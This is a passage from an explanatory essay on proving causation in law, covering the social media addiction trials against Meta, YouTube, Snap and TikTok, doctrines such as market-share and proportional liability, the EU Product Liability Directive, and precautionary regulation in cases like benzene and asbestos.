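The companies asked Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. On 22 September 2025 she admitted ten, some with limits. She applied the *Sargon* and *Garner* decisions, which require California judges to examine an expert's reasoning without choosing between scientists.

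The companies mainly objected that no expert could separate the effects of design from those of content. Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist, could not name a study in which two groups saw the same posts but used different features. Kuhl replied that plaintiffs need to prove only that design was a substantial factor, even if content did harm too. She compared this to the case of a dismissed worker who is also going through a divorce. Juries in such cases already have to decide how much of the worker's depression came from the dismissal.

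That is legally sound. Kuhl also reasoned, much less convincingly, that studies which ignored what teenagers were watching tended to suggest that design was responsible. Studies of total use measure posts, friends and features together, so they cannot show that design, rather than content, is to blame.

Eva Telzer, a neuroscientist, believes that social media causes depressed mood in teenagers. The companies pointed out that she had told a newspaper her best-known brain-imaging study could not support causal claims. They also pointed to a 2025 paper she co-wrote, which called the links with well-being "inconclusive". Judge Kuhl said that studies that prove little individually may prove more together, and that the companies could question Telzer about the paper in front of a jury. She also criticised the companies for quoting Telzer from a video interview in which she had not said those words.

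The companies complained that Twenge had learned about Bradford Hill's nine considerations from another expert's blog post. Kuhl did not think this made Twenge's analysis unreliable. Twenge had discussed the studies that conflicted with her conclusions, including Orben and Przybylski's, and explained why they had not changed her mind, whereas the expert excluded in *Onglyza* had ignored the studies that conflicted with his.

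Kuhl excluded one expert, Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats young people who harm themselves. Meta had appointed her to an advisory panel on suicide, but she had not reviewed the research systematically, and Kuhl found that she had no method for connecting her patients' experiences to particular platform features. Kuhl also limited the testimony of Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineer. He could testify that endless scrolling encourages excessive use, which he had studied at work, but not that excessive use makes children ill.

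Kuhl did not rule that the ten experts were right, and a stricter judge might have excluded more of them.

### A school district's circumstantial evidence

Breathitt County's school district had an easier case to make than a teenager suing over an illness, because it was suing over its own costs and did not have to prove that an app had caused anyone's depression. It claimed $62,330 for items such as phone storage and monitoring software, $2,183 for damage from a TikTok challenge, and between $2.2 million and $3 million for staff time.

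The companies said Breathitt could not show that the few features it was allowed to challenge had caused the harm it alleged. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in the same February 2026 order that rejected their defence on time limits. Under Kentucky law, a "substantial factor" need not be the main cause, and jurors may infer causation from circumstantial evidence if the inference is probable, not merely possible.

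The district could show that nearly a fifth of its sixth graders said they checked social media every couple of minutes, although most sixth graders are under 13, the platforms' minimum age. Jurors could infer that proper age checks would have kept underage students off the platforms. Only 0.38% of young people's Instagram accounts used parental controls, and Meta's projections suggested that more than 99% of teenagers would never turn on its tool for limiting screen time. Jurors could decide that better tools would have reduced the disruption.

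The judge also let Breathitt sue all the companies together without working out each one's share of the harm. Kevin Hardwick had tried something similar against ten PFAS companies and failed because he could not say whose chemicals were in his blood. Breathitt, however, had evidence that its pupils used all the platforms.

The argument is weak where it links the missing tools to the disruption. Children are good at getting round age checks, and pupils without Instagram might have played games in class instead. Breathitt's case ended in a settlement, so no jury decided how much difference the tools would have made.

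### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff in the first Los Angeles bellwether trial was a 20-year-old from Chico, whom the court identified as K.G.M. She said that she started watching YouTube at six and joined Instagram at nine, and that compulsive use led to depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial on undisclosed terms.

Meta's lawyers argued that K.G.M. had faced serious difficulties before she used social media, including conflict at home, and that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause of her illness. Both companies told the jury that their platforms are safe for most young users, Scientific American reported. That may well be true, but it would not help them if she belonged to a vulnerable minority. Google said in a statement after the trial that YouTube, which it owns, was a streaming platform and "not a social media site",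 according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

The jurors reported a stalemate over one of the companies, and Kuhl warned that she might have to order a partial retrial, according to Fox LA's *Jury deadlocked in landmark Meta, Youtube social media addiction trial*. On 25 March 2026, after about 43 hours of deliberation, they found both companies liable. Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that they awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70% of it. They then added $3 million in punitive damages, which California allows only for malice, oppression or fraud.

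Meta and YouTube asked Kuhl for a new trial, or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict (MyNewsLA's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026)). She refused. Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, with its arguments to follow. YouTube also appealed. An appeal court could reject Kuhl's reading of Section 230 and overturn the verdict without ruling on the science.

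No later Los Angeles case has reached a verdict. One plaintiff, R.K.C., dropped the claim against Meta. Another, K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, settled with Meta on 30 October, during jury selection (MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026)). Three days later Snap settled with her and with a 16-year-old, S.J., which ended the second bellwether trial before it had properly begun, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. The terms are secret, so other families can learn very little from these settlements.

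### New Mexico and the other states

The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state accused the company of misleading the public about the safety of its platforms, including the risk to children from predatory adults. Jurors counted thousands of violations of consumer protection law, each of which added to the penalty, and did not have to decide what had made any particular child ill.

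In August the judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million to address harm to young people. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that he also told Meta to post warnings and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Meta disagrees with the result.

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial against Meta in Oakland that same month, with 25 more states waiting their turn. The states wanted around $200 billion, according to a caption in Education Week's *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026). Meta settled in the second week of the trial, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts the deal at $17 billion for 47 states, while ABC News reported 48 states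 and up to $18 billion. The settlement also ended a separate trial in Tennessee. Florida didn't join because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

Meta must also change its products. *3 things districts need to know* (Arundel, 2026) lists daily time limits and a school-day block on notifications among the promised changes. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that school districts could not sue over the lack of default time limits or school-hours blocks, so the states obtained by agreement something Breathitt could not have won from a jury.

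The settlement does not prove that Instagram harms children. If Meta had thought there was only a one in ten chance of losing the full $200 billion, its expected loss would still have been $20 billion, more than it agreed to pay. Settling also let Meta avoid weeks of damaging testimony. Breast implant makers likewise settled claims for diseases that their product probably had not caused.

### Faster justice or premature verdicts?

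Courts may have learned from tobacco. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) suggested that the K.G.M. verdict could put the companies in the same category as cigarette and opioid makers. For four decades, cigarette companies fought every smoker who sued them. The families suing social media companies shared lawyers and experts from the start, obtained internal documents within a few years, and had state governments suing alongside them. If the products are harmful, these advantages meant that children did not have to wait for scientists to agree before courts acted.

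The other reading is that jurors decided a question that scientists had not settled. The comparison with tobacco is weakest on this point. Doll and Hill found an odds ratio of 14 for lung cancer in smokers in 1950, and no study of social media has found one close to that. By the time cigarette companies paid, the science had been settled for more than thirty years. If the larger studies now under way find no harm, K.G.M.'s verdict may look like the early jury awards over Bendectin.

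This criticism of the K.G.M. verdict is fair, but it exaggerates what the jury decided. Jurors had to decide whether two products were more likely than not a substantial factor in one woman's illness. That could be true even if the products don't harm the average teenager, and "more likely than not" is a much lower standard of proof than scientists use. Still, to find for her, the jury had to accept that the platforms can cause such an illness, and the evidence on that general question is more evenly balanced than the size of the later settlement might suggest.

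The criticism has little bearing on New Mexico's first verdict, because a company can mislead parents about predators or underage users regardless of how strongly Instagram use correlates with depression. Governments won far more money than K.G.M. partly because their claims, like the states' claims against the tobacco companies, depended less on disputed science.

### The four dates

| Event | Social media and children's mental health |
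|---|---|
| First credible public warning | 2017 |
| First internal knowledge | 2019 at the latest |
| First lawsuit | 2022 |
| First lasting payment | 2026 |

Twenge published her survey findings in 2017, but they could not show cause, and some researchers would say that nobody has yet given a credible warning of serious harm. When Meta knew of any harm is also open to argument. In 2021 the whistle-blower Frances Haugen made public a 2019 Meta slide, which said that Instagram made body image issues worse "for one in three teen girls". The figure came from self-reports by girls who already felt bad about their bodies, so it is weaker evidence than DuPont's tests of its neighbours' water.

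In January 2022 Tammy Rodriguez of Connecticut sued Meta and Snap over the suicide of her eleven-year-old daughter. The first payments presumably came from Snap and TikTok, which settled with K.G.M. four years later for undisclosed amounts. K.G.M. also won an award against Meta and YouTube, but it does not count as a lasting payment while the appeals continue.

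## Rules and claims that lighten the burden of proof

K.G.M. had to persuade jurors that Instagram and YouTube had helped make her ill, but the states that settled with Meta did not have to prove that about anyone. Plaintiffs can avoid a scientific dispute by choosing a claim that does not require proof of illness. Judges and legislators have also changed what sick people must prove, often after a group of claimants had lost, or was about to lose, for a reason that seemed unfair.

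### When nobody knows who made the drug

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers in Boston compared eight young women who had a very rare vaginal cancer with 32 who did not. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the other 32 had. Scientists soon accepted that DES could cause this cancer. But around 200 companies had sold the drug, all using the same formula, and twenty years later few daughters could find out which company had made the pills their mothers took.

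In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court ruled four to three that Judith Sindell could sue makers of DES without identifying which one had made the pills her mother took. She still had to prove that DES had injured her, and she had to sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company then had to prove that it could not have made the pills. Any company that could not prove this would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market.

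This is called market-share liability. A company that sold 20% of the DES probably supplied the pills that injured about 200 of every 1,000 daughters, so paying 20% of all 1,000 losses costs it about the same as paying those 200 in full. The dissenting judges objected that in any one case the company had probably not made the pills. In 1988 the same court decided that no company should pay more than its own share, so a daughter now cannot recover the share of any maker she cannot sue. New York's highest court went further in 1989 and made companies pay even if they could prove that a particular mother had taken another company's pills.

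Illinois rejected the idea altogether. Courts have mostly refused to use it for asbestos, because asbestos products differ in how much dust they release, so a company's sales do not measure the risk it created. The rule also does not help people whose illness scientists cannot explain. It would help the solvent maker's neighbour only if several companies had sold an identical solvent and she could already prove that it had caused her cancer.

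### Raising the risk

James McGhee cleaned brick kilns in Scotland. His employer provided no showers, so he cycled home covered in brick dust, and he developed dermatitis. Doctors agreed that the dust had caused it and that washing at work would have reduced the risk, but they could not say that a shower would probably have prevented it. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let him recover damages because the lack of showers had materially increased his risk.

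The Lords soon limited this. In a 1988 case, a premature baby had gone blind after a hospital gave him too much oxygen, but four conditions common in premature babies could also have blinded him. The Lords refused to treat the extra risk from the oxygen as proof that it had caused his blindness, because it might not have contributed at all.

They returned to the idea in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), which concerned mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs almost always caused by asbestos. The men had breathed asbestos while working for several negligent employers, and each employer could argue that the fatal fibres had probably come from another. Under *Fairchild*, as Lee explains, a claimant must show that the employer's negligence increased his risk of mesothelioma, that he then developed it, and that nobody can prove whose asbestos was responsible. An employer gains no defence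 by showing that others also exposed the claimant.

In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords held that each employer should pay only for its share of the total risk. Barker had worked with asbestos for two companies and while self-employed. Many old employers no longer existed and had no traceable insurer, so claimants would have lost those shares of their compensation. Within three months Parliament restored full payment for mesothelioma. The *Barker* rule still applies to other diseases that fall under *Fairchild*.

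The result can be harsh on an employer. Enid Costello worked in the office of a factory that made steel drums, and died of mesothelioma. The trial judge put her risk from asbestos in the general environment at 24 in a million, and the extra risk from the factory at about 4.4 in a million. Her relative risk was therefore 1.18, and the probability that the factory had caused her illness was about 15%. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the Supreme Court still held the employer liable, and under Parliament's rule it had to pay full compensation.

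In the same case, Lord Rodger distinguished between proving that a defendant probably injured someone and proving that it actually did. He thought statistics alone could establish only the first. English law may therefore refuse a claimant with some other cancer when there is a 60% probability that the defendant caused it, while compensating Costello's family in full at 15%. It is hard to find a better justification for this difference than the Lords' wish to help asbestos victims without changing the rules for everyone else.

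### Paying by probability

Proportional liability pays claimants according to the probability of causation. Suppose 1,000 people who used a solvent have kidney cancer, the relative risk is 1.5, and each of them has lost $300,000. The probability of causation is (1.5 − 1) / 1.5, or one in three. The solvent therefore caused about 333 of the cancers and $100 million of the losses, but nobody can tell which 333 people it harmed.

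| | All or nothing | Proportional |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each claimant receives | $0 | $100,000 |
| The company pays | $0 | $100 million |
| The 333 people it harmed receive | $0 | $33 million |
| The other 667 receive | $0 | $67 million |

Under proportional liability the company pays for exactly the harm it did, so it has the right incentive to make the solvent safer. But two-thirds of the money goes to people the company did not harm. If the aim is to give each person what she is owed, the ordinary rule does better here, because its only error is to leave the 333 victims $100 million short. Proportional liability leaves them $67 million short and pays another $67 million to people who are not owed it, for a total error of about $133 million.

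The choice depends on whether the law is mainly meant to deter companies or to correct individual wrongs. Proportional liability has the further advantage that a company can no longer escape the whole bill by prolonging a scientific disagreement. If scientists think the relative risk could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2, the company could owe between $27 million and $150 million, and both sides will argue over the figure.

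Proportional liability works less well for very small risks. At a relative risk of 1.05, everyone with the disease would have a claim, but each claimant would get about $14,000, which would not pay for an expert witness. Courts in many American states already award patients damages for a lost chance of recovery when a doctor diagnoses them late, but courts have seldom applied the same idea to chemical exposure.

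Geistfeld mentions a rougher version by the legal scholar Heidi Li Feldman, who suggested that claimants who can show strong scientific uncertainty might recover half their losses. If animal and laboratory studies identify a real human carcinogen 30% of the time, as Geistfeld assumes, companies would pay the equivalent of 50 full losses for every hundred claims, although they caused only 30.

### Presumptions written by legislatures

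A legislature can create a presumption of causation for one group. Under the federal black lung law, a miner who has worked underground for at least 15 years and has a totally disabling lung condition does not have to prove that coal dust caused it. The mining company must instead show that he does not have black lung disease, or that the disease played no part in his disability. Congress ended this presumption for new claims in the early 1980s and restored it in 2010.

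Without such a scheme, lawsuits can drive makers of a useful product out of the market, as happened with vaccines. In the early 1980s, American parents sued the makers of a whooping cough vaccine, which they blamed for brain damage. Two of the three manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). In 1986 Congress set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose. If a child has a listed injury within a set time after vaccination, the fund pays unless the government proves another cause.

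In 2006, Australian researchers tested 14 patients with brain damage that doctors had attributed to the vaccine, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe epilepsy. The fund had therefore probably compensated some families for injuries the vaccine did not cause. But it spread the cost across many payers, and companies kept making vaccines.

Evidence on the wider effects of liability is mixed. The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that companies facing moderate liability costs spent more on research, while those facing very high costs spent less. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that inventors patented fewer medical implants after suppliers of the plastics used in them began to fear lawsuits. Both studies measured the overall burden of liability, so neither shows what a lighter burden of proof would do by itself.

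The Camp Lejeune Justice Act of 2022 changed the standard of proof. From the 1950s until the late 1980s, marines and their families at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, drank water contaminated with solvents and benzene. Judges dismissed their earlier lawsuits, partly because of the state's ten-year statute of repose, which also defeated the residents in *Waldburger*. The Act set that deadline aside and gave people who had spent at least 30 days at the base two years to sue the federal government. They must show that a causal link between the water and their harm is "at least as likely as not".

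When the evidence is evenly balanced, the sick person now wins, as under the "true doubt" rule that the Supreme Court struck down in 1994. This makes little difference for specific causation, because it helps only a claimant whose relative risk is exactly 2. It matters more for general causation, since scientists often grade evidence in broad categories. A federal health agency's 2017 review of the Camp Lejeune chemicals had a category for evidence that was at least evenly balanced, and a disease in that category would fail the usual "more likely than not" test.

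The Act has helped claimants less than many of them hoped, because the court handling the cases ruled in 2024 that each claimant must still prove specific causation. The Act is also weak evidence that legislators would impose the same standard on private companies, because Congress was making the government pay for harm from its own water.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, lightens the burden of proof for nearly all products. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and older ones stay under the 1985 rules. Software counts as a product, whether people install it or use it online, unless it is free, open-source and supplied outside any business. People can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private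 data.

Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a company can be liable without being at fault. The claimant must still prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a judge can order the company to disclose relevant documents, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose them, the court presumes that the product was defective. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes disclosure as a significant change in countries where claimants have traditionally had little access to a company's files. Disclosure will help less against a company that never tested its product, because there are no test results to disclose.

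The court also presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. Under the directive's preamble, judges should decide what is typical mainly from similar cases. The presumption therefore helps later claimants more than the first ones, who have few or no similar cases to cite.

A third presumption deals with scientific doubt. If a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" because the science or technology is complex, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her illness, is likely. The company must then disprove it. The preamble gives the example of a medicine and a later disease. Also under the preamble, a person suing over an AI system need not explain its inner workings.

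Suppose the neighbour lived in Europe and sued over the cans in her garage with evidence from animal tests but no study of people. An American judge might exclude her expert, but a European judge could decide that the missing studies make proof excessively difficult and that the animal tests make a causal link likely. The solvent maker would then lose unless it produced evidence that the solvent was not to blame, so the lack of research would hurt the company instead of her.

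How much the directive helps claimants depends on the word "likely", which it does not define. The preamble contrasts the term with national standards that often require "a high degree of probability", so claimants in countries with those standards should benefit. Where the standard is already a probability of more than 50%, the directive will change little unless judges accept something lower. And if animal tests are right only 30% of the time, as in Geistfeld's example, a judge might reasonably decide that they do not make the link likely.

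### What European companies can still argue

The company can still use a state-of-the-art defence, but it must prove that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. This is stricter than California's rule on which risks count as knowable. An adviser to the EU's highest court said in 1997 that one isolated scientific opinion could defeat the defence, although he would have excused a European manufacturer for missing an article in a local Chinese-language journal in Manchuria. The test does not depend on what the company itself knew, but a company that had privately found the defect could hardly prove that nobody could discover it.

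For software, the relevant period lasts as long as the maker can supply updates, so a developer cannot rely on what scientists knew on the day of release.

States may drop the defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. Finland has long done without it and plans to continue. Geistfeld, who otherwise defends the traditional burden of proof, accepts that making companies liable for unknowable risks would give them the best incentive to do research. The objection is that companies and their insurers cannot price a danger that nobody has thought of.

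A claimant must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. She must also sue within ten years of the product going on sale, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The mechanic who bought his solvent in 1980 and learned of his cancer in 2005 would have had to sue in 2005, seven years before the large study that proved the danger. Mesothelioma often takes more than 30 years to develop, so even the 25-year limit is too short for some slow-developing diseases.

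### A deadline most states were missing

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany's parliament passed its law in early October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A Swedish committee backed a bill on 19 November, with a proposed starting date of 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Januschewsky complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. Until a state passes its law, people there generally cannot rely on the new rules against a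 private company.

The national laws also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier to show excessive difficulties, but Reed Smith points out that the directive does not clearly allow this. Judges may have to decide whether it does. The EU's first official evaluation of the directive is due by December 2030, so there is no evidence yet of how it affects claimants or prices.

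The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people suing over harm from careless use or development of AI. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the carelessness had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

This left a gap, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses, and businesses cannot claim under it. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, and the centre-right replied that the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act sets safety duties but does not itself give injured people a right to damages.

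### Claims without a sick claimant

Consumer deception claims, like New Mexico's against Meta, depend on what a company told its customers, not on whether its product made anyone ill. In 2024 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $700 million to more than forty states that accused it of misleading people about the safety of its talcum powder, while still disputing in court that the powder caused cancer. These claims are weaker against a company that kept quiet or whose statements a regulator had permitted. An Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion in 2003 for selling "light" cigarettes as safer, but the state's Supreme Court threw out the award in 2005 because it concluded that federal regulators had permitted the word.

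In a public nuisance claim, a government can rely on statistics for a whole city, because it is not seeking compensation for any one resident's illness. Opioid lawsuits based largely on public nuisance led drug makers, distributors and pharmacies to agree to pay more than $50 billion.

Judges have become wary of public nuisance claims against manufacturers. Rhode Island's Supreme Court overturned a verdict against lead-paint makers in 2008, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint after selling it. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021, and Ohio's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that state law did not allow such claims over products. These courts had reason to be wary, because almost any widely sold product harms somebody, and without a requirement to prove a defect it is hard to say which lawful sales are a nuisance.

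Not every state allows medical monitoring claims, like the one the Parkersburg residents made for the cost of tests. *The Data Gap* (Cecot, 2020) reports that in 2005 thirteen states and the District of Columbia allowed such claims without a present injury, and sixteen states had rejected them. In 1997 the US Supreme Court refused a lump sum for future tests to a railway pipefitter who had been covered in asbestos at work. It feared that millions of healthy people would make similar claims and leave less money for the sick.

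Claims for medical monitoring also require scientific evidence. Plaintiffs must show that doctors know which disease to test for and that early treatment helps. People exposed to an unstudied chemical usually cannot show either.

### Ordering the company to pay for research

Cecot proposes a new legal claim for people exposed to a substance that no reliable study has examined. In some circumstances, a court could set up a scientific panel to follow their health, and the defendant would pay for it. The model is the C8 Science Panel, although DuPont had agreed to that one. Like Geistfeld, Cecot thinks no single claimant will pay for a large study, and she adds that a trial between hired experts is a poor way to do new research. A finding that the substance is safe would also be useful.

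The cost of a study could ruin a small company. Cecot cites a defendant, Tonawanda Coke in New York State, that went bankrupt after a court made it pay for a $12 million study. But the company had committed environmental crimes and also owed a fine of about the same size, so the study was probably not the only reason it failed.

Court-ordered research would fill gaps, but it would not persuade many companies to test their products voluntarily. In the earlier example, testing would cost the solvent maker $102 million on average, and staying ignorant would cost $10 million. Suppose there is now a 30% chance that a court will order the study anyway:

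**Expected cost of not testing = (0.3 × $102 million) + (0.7 × $10 million) = $37.6 million**

Waiting would still be cheaper. Wagner proposes a stronger remedy, in which courts would presume that an inadequately tested product caused the claimant's harm. The solvent maker would then risk the full $500 million whether or not its product was dangerous, and spending $102 million on testing would look cheap by comparison.

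Geistfeld's objection to shifting the burden applies here too, because a company might have to pay for its customers' cancers for years before a study showed that its untested solvent was safe. A judge could avoid this by pausing the claims until the study was finished, as DuPont and the Parkersburg residents agreed to do, but people who were already ill would have to wait for the results.

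## Precautionary standards in regulation

In *Ethyl*, EPA had to show that leaded petrol posed a significant risk, but did not have to prove harm. Many other rules are also called precautionary, and they differ in who bears the burden of proof.

### Three versions of precaution

The mildest version of the precautionary standard appears in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under Principle 15, a country facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Anyone who wants a chemical restricted must still show that the threat is serious and that the measure is worth its cost.

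EU law lets an authority restrict a product to protect health even when the evidence is incomplete. The authority must first show, through a scientific assessment, that the risk is more than a guess. The company doesn't have to prove that its product is safe, but if it challenges the restriction in court, it must show that the authority made an obvious error, which is difficult when the evidence is mixed.

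The producer of a new medicine carries the burden of proof. It cannot sell the drug until it has shown a regulator, usually through randomised trials, that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. After approval, part of that burden shifts back to the regulator. In 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance held that new data casting doubt on a drug's safety or efficacy are enough to reopen its approval. But it annulled the European Commission's withdrawal of several slimming drugs, partly because the conditions for withdrawal had not been met.

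REACH, the EU's main chemicals law since 2007, makes producers supply much of the evidence about a chemical's safety but often leaves regulators to prove the danger. A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data. For listed substances of very high concern, the company must also get permission for each use. To restrict any other chemical, the authorities must show that it poses an unacceptable risk.

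### Iron ore waste in Lake Superior

Reserve Mining processed low-grade iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and dumped the waste in Lake Superior. The waste contained fibres resembling asbestos, which reached Duluth's drinking water. Inhaled asbestos causes cancer, but nobody knew whether swallowing it did. The federal government and three states sued. In *United States v. Reserve Mining Company* (1974), the trial judge found a serious health hazard and ordered the company to stop dumping, although he could not say how large the hazard was, partly because asbestos diseases take 15 to 20 years to appear.

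Three appeal judges suspended his order because the governments had not shown a demonstrable hazard. Environmental Law Reporter (1974) described the opposing argument that the party with the best access to information, here the company, should bear the greater burden.

The full Eighth Circuit held in *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975) that a "potential threat" to public health was serious enough to justify a court order. But the danger was neither imminent nor certain, and Resources' *Compromise on Taconite* reports that the plant produced 12% of the country's iron ore. The court let the plant stay open if Reserve moved its dumping to land. The company put the cost of one possible site at $243 million, less than half its earlier estimate for land disposal, according to Resources' *Toxic Waters*.

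The judges chose a milder remedy because the evidence was weak, whereas a Duluth resident suing over cancer would have lost outright on the same evidence. Early follow-up studies found no clear rise in cancer from the city's water, so closing the plant at once might have eliminated thousands of jobs for little gain in health.

### Benzene and "significant risk"

In 1978 OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had linked benzene to leukaemia in workers who breathed much larger amounts. OSHA presumed that a carcinogen has no safe level unless someone proves otherwise, so it chose the lowest limit it thought industry could meet. The new limit would have reduced exposure for about 35,000 workers and required employers to spend about $266 million on equipment and about $200 million on first-year running costs.

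In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on benzene exposure by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, said OSHA had wrongly made industry prove that benzene was safe, and that the agency had to show that exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not presented a "significant risk".

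Under that test, OSHA must be more than 50% sure that the risk is significant, but the chance of harm can be far below 50%. Stevens thought a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was plainly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour. He did not require scientific certainty, and he allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions when interpreting the data.

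OSHA might have met this test with its opponents' figures. Industry witnesses had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, if the workforce stayed the same, that would be 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half the risk in Stevens's petrol example. OSHA had rejected this estimate without offering its own.

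Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. Workers waited nine years for the limit of 1 part per million, which OSHA reinstated in 1987, this time with calculations of the risk. Stevens's test didn't require the agency to show that a limit was worth its cost. The Supreme Court confirmed in a 1981 case about cotton dust that OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits for such hazards, as long as industry could feasibly comply.

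### The asbestos ban that failed

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required EPA to consider costs. The agency could restrict a chemical already on the market only if it posed an "unreasonable risk", and it had to choose the least burdensome remedy that was adequate. EPA started work on asbestos in 1979 and banned nearly all products containing it in 1989. A unanimous Fifth Circuit panel threw out the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

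EPA had estimated that the asbestos ban would save 148 lives, after discounting future deaths, at a cost of $450–800 million. That is about $3–5 million per life on average, but the cost varied widely between products. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at $43–76 million each. EPA defended this cost by pointing to lives the ban would save after 2000, which it had chosen not to count. The judges replied that EPA could not stop counting after thirteen years and then use the uncounted lives to justify any price.

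They also criticised EPA for comparing the ban only with taking no further action. EPA had not calculated what warning labels or stricter workplace controls would achieve, and it had refused to assess the materials that would replace asbestos, even though some were known carcinogens.

The criticism of the counting was fair, and a longer count would probably have helped EPA. The demand that EPA calculate the costs and benefits of each milder option was harder to meet, since ten years of work and a 45,000-page record had not been enough. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) reports that EPA did not reissue the rule and never again tried to ban an existing chemical under the old law.

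Rothschild went through EPA's archives and argues that EPA could have passed the law's cost-benefit test if it had counted and priced the benefits using information it already had. Many people had concluded that the test made bans impossible. She also blames disputes with the White House budget office over whether EPA or OSHA should regulate asbestos.

Since Congress changed the law in 2016, EPA may no longer consider costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. It still considers them when it chooses a remedy, but it no longer has to pick the least burdensome one. In exchange, Democrats accepted wider limits on state chemical laws, which numbered more than 1,100. Rothschild thinks they made the wrong bargain, because EPA still has to measure the harm even when it doesn't weigh it against costs.

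The EPA left old uses of asbestos, such as insulation already in buildings, out of its risk evaluation. A federal appeals court ruled against excluding such uses in 2019 (EPA, 2021). In March 2024, the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported, 35 years after it first tried to ban asbestos.

### Pfizer's antibiotic

European farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. Denmark banned one of them, virginiamycin, because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass the resistance to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought the evidence did not justify a ban. A new experiment on live rats gave more evidence that resistance could transfer, but the committee said it added nothing new. In December 1998 the EU's governments still banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics, and Pfizer, the world's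 only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

It lost in 2002. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains that the Court of First Instance did not require conclusive evidence that the danger was real, but that a ban could not rest on "mere conjecture". The authorities had to get the best scientific assessment available in the time they had, and they could overrule their own scientific committee only by giving reasons of at least equal scientific quality. They also could not demand "zero risk", according to the court's press release (Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals*, 2002).

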